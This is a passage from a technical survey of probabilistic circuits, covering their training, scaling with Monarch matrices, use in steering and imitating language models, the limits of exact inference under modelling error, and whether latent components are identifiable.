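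Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, compared the effects of structure and size in hidden Chow-Liu trees trained on small image crops. Replacing a baseline tree with the best of ten candidates improved the score by about 3 to 4 nats per image, while going from 16 latent states to 1,024 improved it by 286. The choice among reasonable trees therefore made little difference, but a badly chosen structure can still hurt performance badly, as it did when Zhao and colleagues gave circuits the wrong vtree for a copying task.

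### Fitting the weights

The standard training method, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between estimating which component produced each example and refitting each component to the examples credited to it.

This example uses the original hiring circuit and ten new applicants. The last column of the table is the probability that an applicant of each kind came from the first component. For hired applicants with G=1, it is 0.6 × 0.56 / 0.352, or 0.955.

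| Applicant | Number | Probability under the circuit | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G=1, hired | 5 | 0.352 | 0.955 |
| G=1, not hired | 1 | 0.148 | 0.568 |
| G=0, hired | 1 | 0.208 | 0.692 |
| G=0, not hired | 3 | 0.292 | 0.123 |

The first component's shares add up to 6.40 of the ten applicants, so its new weight is 0.64. The hired applicants make up 5.46 of that 6.40, so the component's hiring rate rises from 0.8 to 0.85. The same calculation raises its P(G=1) from 0.7 to 0.83. After the program updates the second component too, the circuit gives "G=1, hired" a probability of 0.466, up from 0.352 and closer to the 0.5 in the data. The program then computes new shares and repeats the update.

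In a deep circuit, the shares become "flows". Each example sends a flow of 1 into the root. A sum node divides its flow among its children in proportion to each edge's weight times the child's value, and a product node passes its whole flow to every child. The new weight of an edge is its total flow over all examples, divided by the total flow through its sum node. Computing every flow takes one pass up the circuit and one pass down, and Peharz and colleagues showed that ordinary software for computing gradients can do this.

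The components need different starting weights. Shao and Liu prove that if they all start identical, EM changes them in the same way and they stay identical.

Standard EM reads the whole data set before each update, which is slow when there are millions of examples. Peharz and colleagues instead computed new weights from a small batch and moved each old weight part of the way towards them. This treats all sum nodes alike, so a node that explains almost nothing in the batch can move as far as one that explains nearly all of it. Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, derived a rule that avoids this:

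$$\theta'_{n,c}\;\propto\;\mathrm{TD}(n)\,\theta_{n,c}+\alpha\,F(n,c).$$

$F(n,c)$ is the average flow along the edge in the batch, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\mathrm{TD}(n)$ is the probability that a random sample from the circuit passes through node $n$. If random samples often pass through a node but it has almost no flow in this batch, the first term dominates and the node's weights barely change. On small ImageNet images, the new rule, which later papers call Anemone, converged faster than earlier methods and fit the data better.

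Large circuits also overfit when data is scarce. *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2025) penalises solutions whose fit changes sharply when the weights change slightly. Computing a standard measure of this sharpness exactly takes a great deal of computation for a neural network, but for a circuit it can be calculated directly from the flows. With hidden Chow-Liu trees and 1 per cent of the training data, the penalty improved test scores by 7 per cent on average over 20 data sets, but it made them 0.3 per cent worse with all the data.

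### Half a million hidden states

A hidden Markov model with $h$ states has an $h\times h$ matrix of transition weights, so doubling the number of states quadruples the number of weights. Many of those weights are unnecessary. In 2022, Dang, Liu and Van den Broeck used this to learn structures by repeatedly pruning a circuit's connections and growing new ones. But the remaining connections followed no regular pattern, so graphics processors couldn't handle them efficiently, which limited how large the circuits could grow.

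Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, removed weights in a regular pattern instead. Suppose there are 10,000 states, each labelled with two numbers from 0 to 99. A dense matrix has one weight for each combination of old and new state, which makes 100 million weights. A Monarch matrix splits the transition into two steps. Step one sets a new first number, with probabilities that depend on both old numbers. Step two sets a new second number, with probabilities that depend on the old second number and the new first one. Each step needs 100 matrices of size 100 × 100, for a total of 2 million weights. In general, a Monarch matrix for $h$ states needs $2h^{3/2}$ weights instead of $h^2$, and any state can still lead to any other.

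The pattern comes from multiplying circuits. The product of two circuits with 100 states each has 10,000 states, and its transition matrix has exactly this pattern. The researchers could therefore train small circuits, multiply them to get starting weights for a large one, and continue training from there. This worked better than starting from random weights at every size they tested.

Zhang and colleagues increased the number of hidden states from $2^{15}$, or 32,768, in the largest dense model to $2^{19}$, or 524,288. By the formula, the new model has about 0.76 billion transition weights, while a dense matrix for the same number of states would have 275 billion. The table shows how well the models fit, and lower scores are better in every row. Bits per character and bits per dimension are the average number of bits the model uses to encode one character or one colour value of a pixel.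 Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Benchmark | Earlier circuit | Monarch circuit | Neural diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | at most 1.47 |
| LM1B, perplexity | 321 | 190 | at most 40 |
| ImageNet32, bits per dimension | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet64, bits per dimension | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40 |

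On text8, which has only 27 characters, the circuit comes fairly close to the neural model. It also beats the pruned-and-grown circuits, which scored 2.60, and generates text about 200 times as fast as an older diffusion model. On LM1B, which has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the gap between the circuit and the neural model is wide. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that circuits have difficulty making sharp predictions over large vocabularies.

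On ImageNet32, the gap is 0.9 bits for each of a picture's 3,072 colour values, so the neural model uses about 2,800 fewer bits per picture. Part of the gap may arise because the circuit models each 8 × 8 patch independently of the others. The neural scores are also old, as they come from models published in 2021 and 2024.

Zhang and colleagues found that they could drop up to 90 per cent of the hidden states while running the text model without a significant loss of fit. This doesn't show that 90 per cent of the states could be permanently deleted. Even if they could, a model with half a million states would still have about 50,000.

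### Does more size still help?

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls it a misconception that probabilistic circuits cannot scale, though it accepts that size can become a bottleneck. This view is fair for running time, and the half-million-state model supports it. For learned circuits, the more pressing problem is that making them larger improves the fit less and less.

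Shao and Liu measured the effect of adding latent states in October 2026, using the Anemone rule. Doubling the states from 16 to 32 improved the score by 97 nats per image, but doubling them from 512 to 1,024 improved it by only 13. The added states captured much less of the dependence between variables than they could have represented. At 1,024 states, choosing a better tree and better starting weights gained nearly 12 nats, almost as much as the last doubling.

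Structure learning hasn't solved this problem so far. Ju's method still did much worse than LearnSPN on data with 69 variables when the paper appeared. Mixing different vtrees didn't help Zhao and colleagues on newspaper text either.

### Circuits inside language models

Some researchers now use circuits as small parts of neural language models so that the models can predict several pieces of text at once, which is faster than predicting them one at a time.

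Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog". A model that predicts all three letters at once, but independently, is equally likely to take each letter from either word. It produces "cat" or "dog" only a quarter of the time, and otherwise produces strings such as "cag" or "dot". A circuit with one sum node and two components, one for each word, always produces "cat" or "dog" and still predicts all three letters in one step.

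In *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits*, Grivas, Loconte and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to models that write text one byte at a time, which is very slow. They added circuits to existing models, including EvaByte and a byte-level version of Llama 3.2 3B. The choice of circuit determines the trade-off between speed and how much dependence between bytes the model can express.

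Diffusion language models, which fill in many missing tokens at once, have the same problem with independence. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines a neural network's separate prediction for each position with a circuit that represents how positions depend on each other. The network contributes a product of single-variable functions, like the distance penalty in the recourse method, so the combined scores are just as easy to turn into exact probabilities.

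In these hybrids, exact inference covers only the pieces of text the circuit is predicting, given what the neural network has already computed. An auditor could find the exact probability that the third of the next few bytes is a "t", but couldn't learn from the circuit why the network made that byte likely.

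## What is an exact answer worth when the model is wrong?

An exact answer from a circuit can still be badly wrong about the world. Let $p$ be the distribution that produced the data and $q$ the circuit's distribution. For any event $A$,

$$\text{answer}-p(A)=\underbrace{\text{answer}-q(A)}_{\text{computational error}}+\underbrace{q(A)-p(A)}_{\text{modelling error}}.$$

Exact inference leaves only rounding error in the computation, but it does not reduce the modelling error. Large circuits fit images and text much worse than neural models do, so their modelling error is often substantial.

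### The closest model in the family

Maximum likelihood training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the training records the highest average log-probability. As the number of records grows, that average approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log q_\theta(x)]=-H(p)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the true distribution. The weights affect only the KL divergence, so the best weights are the ones that minimise it. In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White showed what happens if the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of weights reproduces $p$. Under some technical conditions, the estimates still converge, to the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Collecting more data brings the model closer to that member, which may itself be a long way from $p$.

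Suppose the original hiring circuit gives the true distribution, and someone fits a circuit with a single product node, in which G and H are independent. The best fit has P(G=1) = 0.5 and P(H=1) = 0.56, and its divergence from the truth is 0.043 nats. It gets the overall hiring rate exactly right, but its hiring gap is exactly 0, while the true gap is 0.288. More records wouldn't change that. An auditor who asked only about the gap would conclude that the employer treats both groups alike.

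Real circuits may not even reach the closest member of their family, because training can stop at a poorer solution. Shao and Liu split small images into two blocks of pixels in many ways and measured how much information the blocks shared. The average was 3.62 bits in a circuit with 2,048 latent states, while a neural network's estimate for real images was at least 8.37 bits. The circuit's latent states could have carried up to 11 bits, so having too few states doesn't explain the gap.

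### A hazard that costs almost nothing

A small KL divergence means that the model is close to the truth on average. It says much less about any particular query.

Take a hazard that occurs in one case in a thousand, and a model that gives it a probability of one in a million. The model is correct about everything else. Its loss per case is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx0.0069-0.0010=0.0059\text{ nats}.$$

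This is tiny for the field, where two reasonable structures can differ by 0.08 nats on a data set with 16 variables. But an auditor who queries the hazard gets an answer that is a thousand times too low, and so expects one accident in a million cases when about a thousand happen.

The table compares this with other mistakes.

| Quantity | Truth | Model | Loss per case, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
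| Probability of the hazard | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| Probability of a rarer hazard | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000059 |
| Hiring rate in a group that makes up 0.1% of applicants | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| Hiring gap, with G and H independent in the model | 0.288 | 0 | 0.043 |

The rarer an event is, the less an error on it adds to the training loss, and the less training adjusts the weights to correct that error.

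The divergence limits the error in any event's probability to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.054 for the hazard model. The bound rules out a 20-point error in the overall hiring rate, but it is far too coarse for an event with a probability of 0.001. It also doesn't apply to conditional probabilities, so the model in the third row can be wrong by 80 points about a small group.

### Circuits that imitate language models

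The same distinction matters when researchers use circuits to steer large language models. These models write one token at a time, so it is hard to make them satisfy a condition on the whole text, such as "the story must contain the phrase *gets cold*". Ideally, a program would multiply each candidate token's probability by the chance that the finished text will meet the condition if that token comes next. Computing this chance exactly means summing over every possible continuation, which is impractical for a language model but fast for a hidden Markov model.

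Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, therefore train an imitation. Their system, Ctrl-G, generates texts with the language model and fits a hidden Markov model to them. The user expresses the condition $\alpha$ as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads tokens in order and moves between a fixed set of states. For "gets cold", three states are enough: nothing relevant yet, just read "gets", and phrase complete. One backward calculation, over every pairing of a hidden state with an automaton state, gives the chance of success from any point in the text. Ctrl-G then gives each candidate token $v$ the weight

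$$w(v)=p_{\text{lm}}(v\mid\text{text so far})\times p_{\text{hmm}}(\alpha\mid\text{text so far, then }v)$$

and picks the next token with probability proportional to its weight. For example, suppose the language model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the hidden Markov model puts their chances of success at 0.01 and 0.04. The products are 0.007 and 0.012, so the second token becomes the more likely choice, at 63 per cent.

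In story-writing tests, Ctrl-G steered a 7-billion-parameter language model to meet every constraint on phrases and length. GPT-4, given only written instructions, met 57 per cent of the constraints when continuing a story and 36 per cent when filling a gap in one. Human raters, who didn't know the constraints, preferred GPT-4's continuations (4.40 against 4.08 out of 5) and Ctrl-G's insertions (3.67 against 3.44).

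The perfect score doesn't depend on the imitation being accurate. If no continuation of a token can satisfy $\alpha$, the hidden Markov model sums over an empty set and returns 0, however poor a model it is. Its accuracy affects only the choice among tokens that can still lead to valid text. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same guarantee to plans for household robots, using automata that track conditions such as whether a container is open. On 100 simulated tasks, steering raised the share of plans that ran to completion from 1 to 100 per cent, and the share that achieved the goal from 0 to 47 per cent. The guarantee covers only the rules that people wrote into the automaton, so a plan can obey all of them and still fail to achieve the goal.

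Nobody can write an automaton for a property such as toxicity. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) instead uses a classifier that multiplies one weight per token. Because this is a product of single-variable functions, the hidden Markov model can average it exactly over all continuations. With GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 25.4 to 1.6 per cent. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8, and generation took about 10 per cent longer. The average that steers GPT-2 is exact, but the classifier and the distribution over continuations are both approximate, so the method can't guarantee that the text won't be toxic.

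### What the exact number describes

An auditor might want to use such an imitation to estimate, for example, how likely the language model is to reveal a password if a conversation starts a certain way. The answer is exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for the language model. *TRACE* explains that the approximation is made once, when the imitation is trained, and that computations on the imitation are exact after that.

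The imitation can miss a lot. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, trained one on GPT-2 Large and gave it the opening "they fired the coach after just one". Changing "coach" to "employee" barely altered its predictions, although words such as "season" and "game" ought to become much less likely. This is partly because, in a hidden Markov model, everything the earlier text reveals about the later text has to pass through one latent variable. With $h$ states, the two can share at most $\log_2 h$ bits, so doubling the number of states raises the limit by one bit. Ctrl-G's imitation has 32,768 states, which allows at most 15 bits, however long the earlier text is.

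Letting the language model read the context reduces the problem. A small extra layer converts the language model's internal representation into probabilities for the current latent state, and the hidden Markov model computes the rest of the answer exactly. This lowered perplexity by 10 to 15 per cent overall and by 60 per cent for the next token. The 15-bit limit still applies to a model of that size, and a neural network now computes the first step of the answer.

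An imitation is also specific to the kind of text it learned from. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes training one on the same mathematics problems it would be used for, and deliberately letting it overfit, because mathematical reasoning differs so much from ordinary text. This improved control on those problems, but an imitation trained this way is a poor basis for answering questions about other conversations.

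*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) gives a randomised algorithm for a more compact kind of automaton. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all its estimates for a text are within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ of the hidden Markov model's probabilities. The theorem doesn't limit how far those probabilities can be from the language model's.

Exact answers from a wrong model are least reliable for rare events, which are also where exact inference has its greatest advantage over sampling, since one pass can replace billions of samples. Ctrl-G's imitation of the language model was trained on 5 million samples of its output. There is about a 61 per cent chance that a kind of text with a probability of one in ten million appears in none of them. The imitation will still return a precise number for it by combining patterns from more common texts. That number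 could be right, but the training samples contain almost nothing to confirm it.

Language models do have one advantage over the outside world here, which is that they give the exact probability of any complete text. An auditor can use this to correct the imitation:

$$p_{\text{lm}}(\alpha)=p_{\text{hmm}}(\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{hmm}}(\cdot\mid\alpha)}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{lm}}(x)}{p_{\text{hmm}}(x)}\right].$$

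The circuit generates texts that satisfy $\alpha$, and the auditor weights each one by how much more likely it is under the language model than under the circuit. This works if the circuit gives some probability to every relevant text. The result is again a sampling estimate, and if the circuit imitates the language model poorly, a few texts with very large weights can dominate it. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) similarly combines a hidden Markov model with an automaton to propose texts.

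### Unfamiliar inputs

Probabilistic circuits can fail to recognise inputs unlike their training data, although researchers had often assumed that, as proper probability models, they would succeed. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) trained a circuit to classify images and treated an input as unfamiliar if the circuit's class probabilities were too evenly spread. When they set the threshold so that the circuit accepted 95 per cent of images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, it flagged only 24 per cent of images from LSUN, which shows rooms and buildings.

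This is partly because a class probability is a ratio, $p(c,x)/\sum_{c'}p(c',x)$. If a strange image has a probability of $10^{-50}$ with one class and $10^{-60}$ with every other, the ratio for the first class is still almost exactly 1. The circuit computes it correctly, and the result looks like confidence. Checking $p(x)$ itself may not solve the problem, since other generative models that can evaluate or bound it have also had trouble separating familiar from unfamiliar data.

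Ventola and colleagues' remedy is to ask how much the answer would vary if parts of the circuit were missing. Suppose each child of a sum node survives with probability $r$. For children with fixed values $N_i$ and independent deletions, the node's mean and variance are

$$r\sum_iw_iN_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(1-r)\sum_iw_i^2N_i^2.$$

Similar formulas propagate the variance up through the rest of the circuit, so one pass replaces many random trials. In the hiring circuit with $r=0.9$, the answer for G=1, H=1 has a mean of 0.317 and a standard deviation of 0.101. For G=0, H=1, the figures are 0.187 and 0.047. The first answer varies more relative to its mean because nearly all of it comes from one component.

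The method improved detection precision by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7, depending on the data set. In circuits that share nodes, it needs extra assumptions or work to handle the dependence between product nodes. It also measures only how much an answer relies on particular components. If every component gives the hazard a probability near one in a million, deleting some of them won't reveal the mistake.

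### Intervals and worst cases

Another way to express doubt is to return a range. In a credal sum-product network, which Mauá and colleagues introduced in 2017, each sum node has a convex set of possible weights instead of one fixed list. The program finds the ends of the range by choosing the weights that minimise or maximise each sum node's value, as *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) describes. If the first component of the hiring circuit may have any weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall hiring rate lies between 0.50 and 0.62.

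Conditional questions take more care. With the same range of weights, the hiring gap lies between 0.255 and 0.303. Finding the highest and lowest rates for each group separately and then subtracting gives a wider range, 0.187 to 0.371, because it uses different weights for the two groups. Ventola and colleagues describe inference with credal sets as computationally demanding.

The interval is also only as reliable as the graph. In the circuit that treats G and H as independent, the gap is 0 for every choice of weights, so its interval runs from 0 to 0.

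*PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) makes a trained circuit more robust without using any data. It sets two copies of the circuit against each other. The first shifts probability towards cases to which the second assigns low probability, and the second adjusts its weights to do as well as possible against those shifts. A limit $\epsilon$ restricts how much probability the first copy can move and how far, measured by an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for structured-decomposable circuits.

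The table gives average log-likelihoods before and after this treatment, where $\epsilon$ is the number of answers changed in each test record. Ciotinga and colleagues chose the "targeted" changes to hurt the original circuit as much as possible, so the targeted column favours the treated circuit.

| Data set | Answers changed | Unchanged records | Targeted changes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
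| NLTCS | 1 of 16 | −6.09 → −6.79 | −11.26 → −9.31 | −8.41 → −8.04 |
| NLTCS | 5 of 16 | −6.09 → −9.90 | −23.02 → −11.75 | −13.24 → −10.76 |
| Plants | 3 of 69 | −14.46 → −16.16 | −38.81 → −26.69 | −26.26 → −23.31 |
| Netflix | 3 of 100 | −57.59 → −58.09 | −67.12 → −65.06 | −59.56 → −59.69 |

A model that treats every NLTCS answer as a coin flip scores −11.09 regardless of the changes. With five changes, the treated circuit scores slightly lower than that when the changes are targeted and only slightly higher when they are random. This is unsurprising because, if the weights could produce any distribution, the best defence would be the highest-entropy distribution within the permitted distance, which is close to coin flips when $\epsilon$ is large.

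The permitted distance is measured from the trained circuit, and the truth may lie outside it. Even if it doesn't, the treated model may be inaccurate. In the hazard example, a limit of 0.01 includes the true probability of 0.001, but the best defence would put the hazard at about 0.01, ten times too high. Overestimating may be the safer error, but it doesn't give an auditor the actual rate.

### How much data would be enough?

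Statistical guarantees relate a circuit's error to the number of records it learned from. Leland and Choi (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, first assume that the circuit is deterministic, that its structure is known, and that some choice of weights reproduces the truth. To get the error below $\varepsilon$ nats with probability at least $1-\delta$, a circuit with $S$ weights then needs at most

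$$\max\left(\frac{15\,S}{e\,\varepsilon},\;\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

records, where $e\approx2.718$. With 1,324 weights, an error of 0.01 nats and 90 per cent confidence, that is about 730,000 records. The Plants data set, for which they trained a circuit of that size, has 17,412 training records. They also prove that no learning method can manage, in the worst case, with fewer records than a fixed multiple of the number of weights. Without determinism, a polynomial number of records is still enough, but the method in their proof takes exponential time.

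Leland and Choi measure error by the KL divergence from the learned distribution to the true one, which weights each mistake by the *learned* model's probability. This matters for hazards because the model that underestimates the hazard a thousandfold has an error of only 0.001 nats, well within a guarantee of 0.01. They explain that the usual direction, from the true distribution to the learned one, would require learning arbitrarily small probabilities without ever rounding them to zero.

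They also drop the assumptions and derive a bound that anyone can compute from the data and the finished circuit. It limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the circuit and the truth in the probability of any event. That distance never exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. The bound fell below 1 on four of 26 standard training sets. The lowest was 0.17, for a data set with about 180,000 records of 64 variables, which still permits an error of 17 percentage points. The circuits may be more accurate than the high bounds suggest. When records have hundreds of variables, almost no record occurs twice, so the data alone can't determine the whole distribution.

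### Finding the fault

Defenders of exact inference can reply that it at least shows whether an error comes from the model or from the inference. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 samples from a generative model and sees no hazard. The model may give the hazard a very low probability, or it may give it a probability of 0.0001, in which case the auditor had a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. A circuit computes the model's probability exactly. If it returns 0.000001 but 10,000 real records contain ten hazards, the model is wrong, and running the query for longer won't help.

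This makes repairs easier to judge too. Weng and colleagues trained two imitations of the language model Gemma 2B, one on 1 million samples and the other on 10 million, and left everything else the same. With the smaller training set, 3 per cent of prompts led to a toxic continuation, against 2 per cent with the larger one. The inference was exact both times, so it can't account for the difference. (With 1,000 prompts, chance could account for some of it.)

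There is also some evidence that exact answers from a crude model can beat rough answers from a better one. *TRACE* reduced toxicity more than older methods that used neural network classifiers, although its classifier only multiplies token weights. The older methods had to estimate how the text would continue, which is unreliable for rare outcomes. But most of the older methods' scores came from earlier papers, and the methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of exactness.

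A model can be wrong because the model family is too narrow, because the data are biased or too few, or because training stopped at a poor solution. The auditor has to know that the answer is wrong before looking for the cause. For the one-in-a-thousand hazard, 10,000 records are enough to expose the error. For a one-in-a-billion hazard, few organisations will ever have enough records to check the circuit's answer, even though it will have just as many decimal places.

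## Do the components of a sum node mean anything?

An auditor who doubts an answer can look in the circuit for the part that produced it, starting with the sum nodes. Each sum node mixes several components, and a component might stand for something real, such as a type of applicant or a subtype of a disease. In the original hiring circuit, the root mixes two components with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The first has the higher hiring rate, so a reader might interpret them as "strong" and "weak" applicants.

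### A sum node as a hidden choice

Researchers read a sum node as a choice that nobody observed. In the hiring circuit, a latent variable Z takes the value 1 or 2 for each applicant, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and its value determines which component produces G and H. The circuit sums over both possibilities:

$$p(g,h)=\sum_{z}p(z)\,p(g\mid z)\,p(h\mid z).$$

Poon and Domingos made the variable Z explicit by giving each of its values a switch and multiplying each child of the sum node by the matching switch. With two children, turning off one switch leaves a single component, and leaving both on sums Z out and gives back the original circuit.

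Peharz and colleagues noticed that this breaks smoothness when one sum node lies below another. Suppose we replace the first component's input node for H with a second sum node, which mixes hiring rates of 0.9 and 0.5 with weights 0.75 and 0.25. The average is still 0.8, so no answer about G or H changes. If we call the new hidden choice W and add switches for it, the root's first child depends on W and its second child doesn't. Summing the circuit over all values of G, H, Z and W then gives 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4, because the second component counts once for each value of W. The new node's weights give the distribution of W for applicants of the first type but leave it undefined for everyone else.

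Peharz and colleagues fix this by adding a twin sum node, which mixes only W's two switches and has its own weights. They multiply the second component by this twin, so the total becomes 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. When W is summed out, the twin equals 1, so the probabilities of G and H stay the same. They prove that this works for every smooth and decomposable circuit. They also prove that each weight is a conditional probability: the chance of picking that child given that the choices higher up lead to its sum node.

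The twin's weights are arbitrary. If they are 0.5 and 0.5, the overall probability that W=1 is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, that probability is 0.81. Records of G and H can't be used to choose between the two figures. The weights do, however, affect searches for the most probable values of the latent variables. Running max-product on the original circuit is equivalent to giving one state of each twin all the weight, which biases the search towards the shallower parts of the circuit.

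The repair therefore shows that the hidden-choice reading is consistent as probability theory, which justifies training methods such as expectation-maximization. It doesn't connect any state to a human concept or determine how many latent variables there are. Butz, Oliveira and Peharz (2019) point out in *Sum-Product Network Decompilation* that a reader can treat each sum node as its own variable or all of them as one variable, so a learned circuit has "seemingly countless possible interpretations". If a circuit came from a Bayesian network with named hidden variables, their method for converting circuits back into Bayesian networks can recover equivalent variables but not the names.

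### Four circuits for the same hiring data

The weights of a given graph may not be unique either. A two-component circuit for G and H has five adjustable numbers, one for the weights and four for the probabilities inside the components, but the joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables needs only three. Infinitely many settings therefore produce the same distribution, and the table shows four of them.

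| What Z could be | Weights | First component: P(G=1), P(H=1) | Second component: P(G=1), P(H=1) | Chance that a rejected applicant with G=1 came from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden type | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.57 |
| The applicant's group | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.704 | 0, 0.416 | 1 |
| The employer's decision | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.629, 1 | 0.336, 0 | 0 |
| A different hidden type | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.32 | 0.54 |

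All four circuits give the same hiring gap of 0.288, but they suggest different explanations for it. In the first row, G and H are independent within each type. If the type were a qualification, the employer would be treating equally qualified applicants alike. In the second row, Z is the group, and the hiring rate depends on it directly. An auditor who read the components as facts about the applicants might clear the employer using the first circuit but find discrimination using the second. More records of G and H wouldn't help the auditor choose between the circuits, because all four fit them equally well.

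### When the data settle the components

Sometimes the observed distribution does determine the components. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, study models in which the observed variables are independent once the latent class is known. The parameters are identifiable if no other setting gives the same distribution, apart from renumbering the classes. They build on a theorem of Kruskal's, who had pointed out that a table of two variables never has a unique decomposition into two or more classes. Three variables are often enough. Suppose there are $r$ classes, and let $m_i$ be either $r$ or the number of possible values of variable $i$, whichever is smaller. Almost every setting of the parameters is then identifiable when

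$$m_1+m_2+m_3\ge 2(r+1).$$

With two classes and three yes-or-no variables, both sides equal 6. So recording one more fact about each applicant, such as whether they passed a test, would normally determine the two types, as long as the test result is independent of G and H within each type. With more variables, an analyst can group them into three blocks and treat each block as one variable with many values. For 1,024 classes, 21 yes-or-no variables are enough.

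"Almost every" means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible settings. According to *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021), analysts commonly rely on this weaker guarantee. A model can lack it even when it has fewer parameters than the space of distributions has dimensions. Allman and colleagues cite one with three classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 14 parameters and a 15-dimensional space of distributions, but infinitely many settings of its parameters give the same distribution.

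Learned circuits differ in whether they meet such conditions. Allman and colleagues show that hidden Markov models usually do. By their formula, a model with half a million hidden states, for text with a 27-character alphabet, is identifiable from the distribution of any 13 consecutive characters for almost every transition matrix. But the largest hidden Markov models use Monarch matrices, which have zero volume among all transition matrices, so they could all be exceptions.

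In tensorized circuits like the Einsum networks, the components are not unique. Take two sum nodes $N_1$ and $N_2$ from the same block. Both mix the same products below, so a blend of the two is another mixture of those products. Replace $N_1$ with

$$N_1'=0.9\,N_1+0.1\,N_2.$$

A node above that used $0.6N_1+0.4N_2$ can now use $0.667N_1'+0.333N_2$ without changing its value for any input. The adjustment also works when the nodes above first multiply $N_1$ and $N_2$ by a partner from another block. If the weights above are positive, any sufficiently small blend works, so infinitely many circuits with the same graph give identical answers to every query. The adjustment doesn't carry over to hidden Markov models, because each state has its own input distribution and a blend of two states generally isn't a product of the required form.

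Identifiability also assumes that the analyst knows the true distribution exactly, that it belongs to the model family, and that the number of classes is right. A learned circuit is usually misspecified, so its best-fitting components could be unique and still correspond to nothing outside the model.

### How trained circuits use their states

Shao and Liu measured how much dependence circuits learn between two blocks of an image's pixel values. One latent variable carries all of that dependence, so a circuit with 2,048 states can represent at most 11 bits of it. The learned dependence averaged 3.62 bits over 563 ways of splitting the pixel values, and it was less than half of the 11 bits in every split. Each doubling of the number of states raised the limit by one bit, but the learned dependence rose by an average of only 0.23 bits.

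To see where the capacity goes, Shao and Liu break the dependence between blocks $X$ and $Y$ into parts:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X,Y)-\left[I(X;Z\mid Y)+I(Y;Z\mid X)\right].$$

The first term is large when the circuit uses its states evenly. The second is the uncertainty about the state that remains after seeing the whole record. The bracketed term is the information about the state that one block reveals and the other doesn't. In bits, the original hiring circuit gives 0.97 − 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.06, and the version in which Z is the applicant's group gives 1 − 0 − 0.94 = 0.06. Both circuits represent the same distribution, but the second assigns every applicant to a component with certainty, while the first is often unsure. Clear-cut assignments are therefore weak evidence that the components are real.

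Shao and Liu prove that components that start out identical stay identical, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. When they trained circuits from equal weights, rounding errors made the components differ, so any roles the components acquired originated in those errors. The circuits fit about as well as some that started from random noise.

Shao and Liu then followed one latent variable with 256 states through the first 800 updates of a run that started from noise. For a typical image, the circuit's uncertainty about the state fell from the equivalent of 23 equally likely states to about 3 within 50 updates, and to about 2 by update 800. The states' roles took longer to settle. Only 23 per cent of images kept the same most probable state between updates 50 and 400, compared with 48 per cent between updates 400 and 800.

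Assignments were much steadier for the fifth of images that the circuit assigned most confidently at update 400, of which 86 per cent kept their state to update 800. These 800 updates cover only about 13 epochs, and the paper's full training runs last 180 or more, so the roles may settle further.

### States from a neural teacher

If training doesn't give the states a recognisable meaning, a designer can try to supply one. *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation* (Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck, 2022) uses a neural network as a teacher. For text, the teacher is BERT, a language model that turns words in context into lists of numbers called embeddings. To set the latent variable at position 30 in 32-token passages, the method takes the embedding of the last three tokens from each passage and groups similar embeddings into as many clusters as the variable has states.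 The number of a passage's cluster becomes the variable's state for that passage.

Once every training example has a state for every latent variable, fitting the hidden Markov model takes little more than counting. Ordinary training then continues from those weights without the teacher's labels. For images, Liu and colleagues cluster embeddings of small patches, which come from a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. On one image data set, a circuit trained this way with about 25 million weights fit better than a hidden Chow-Liu tree with about 400 million.

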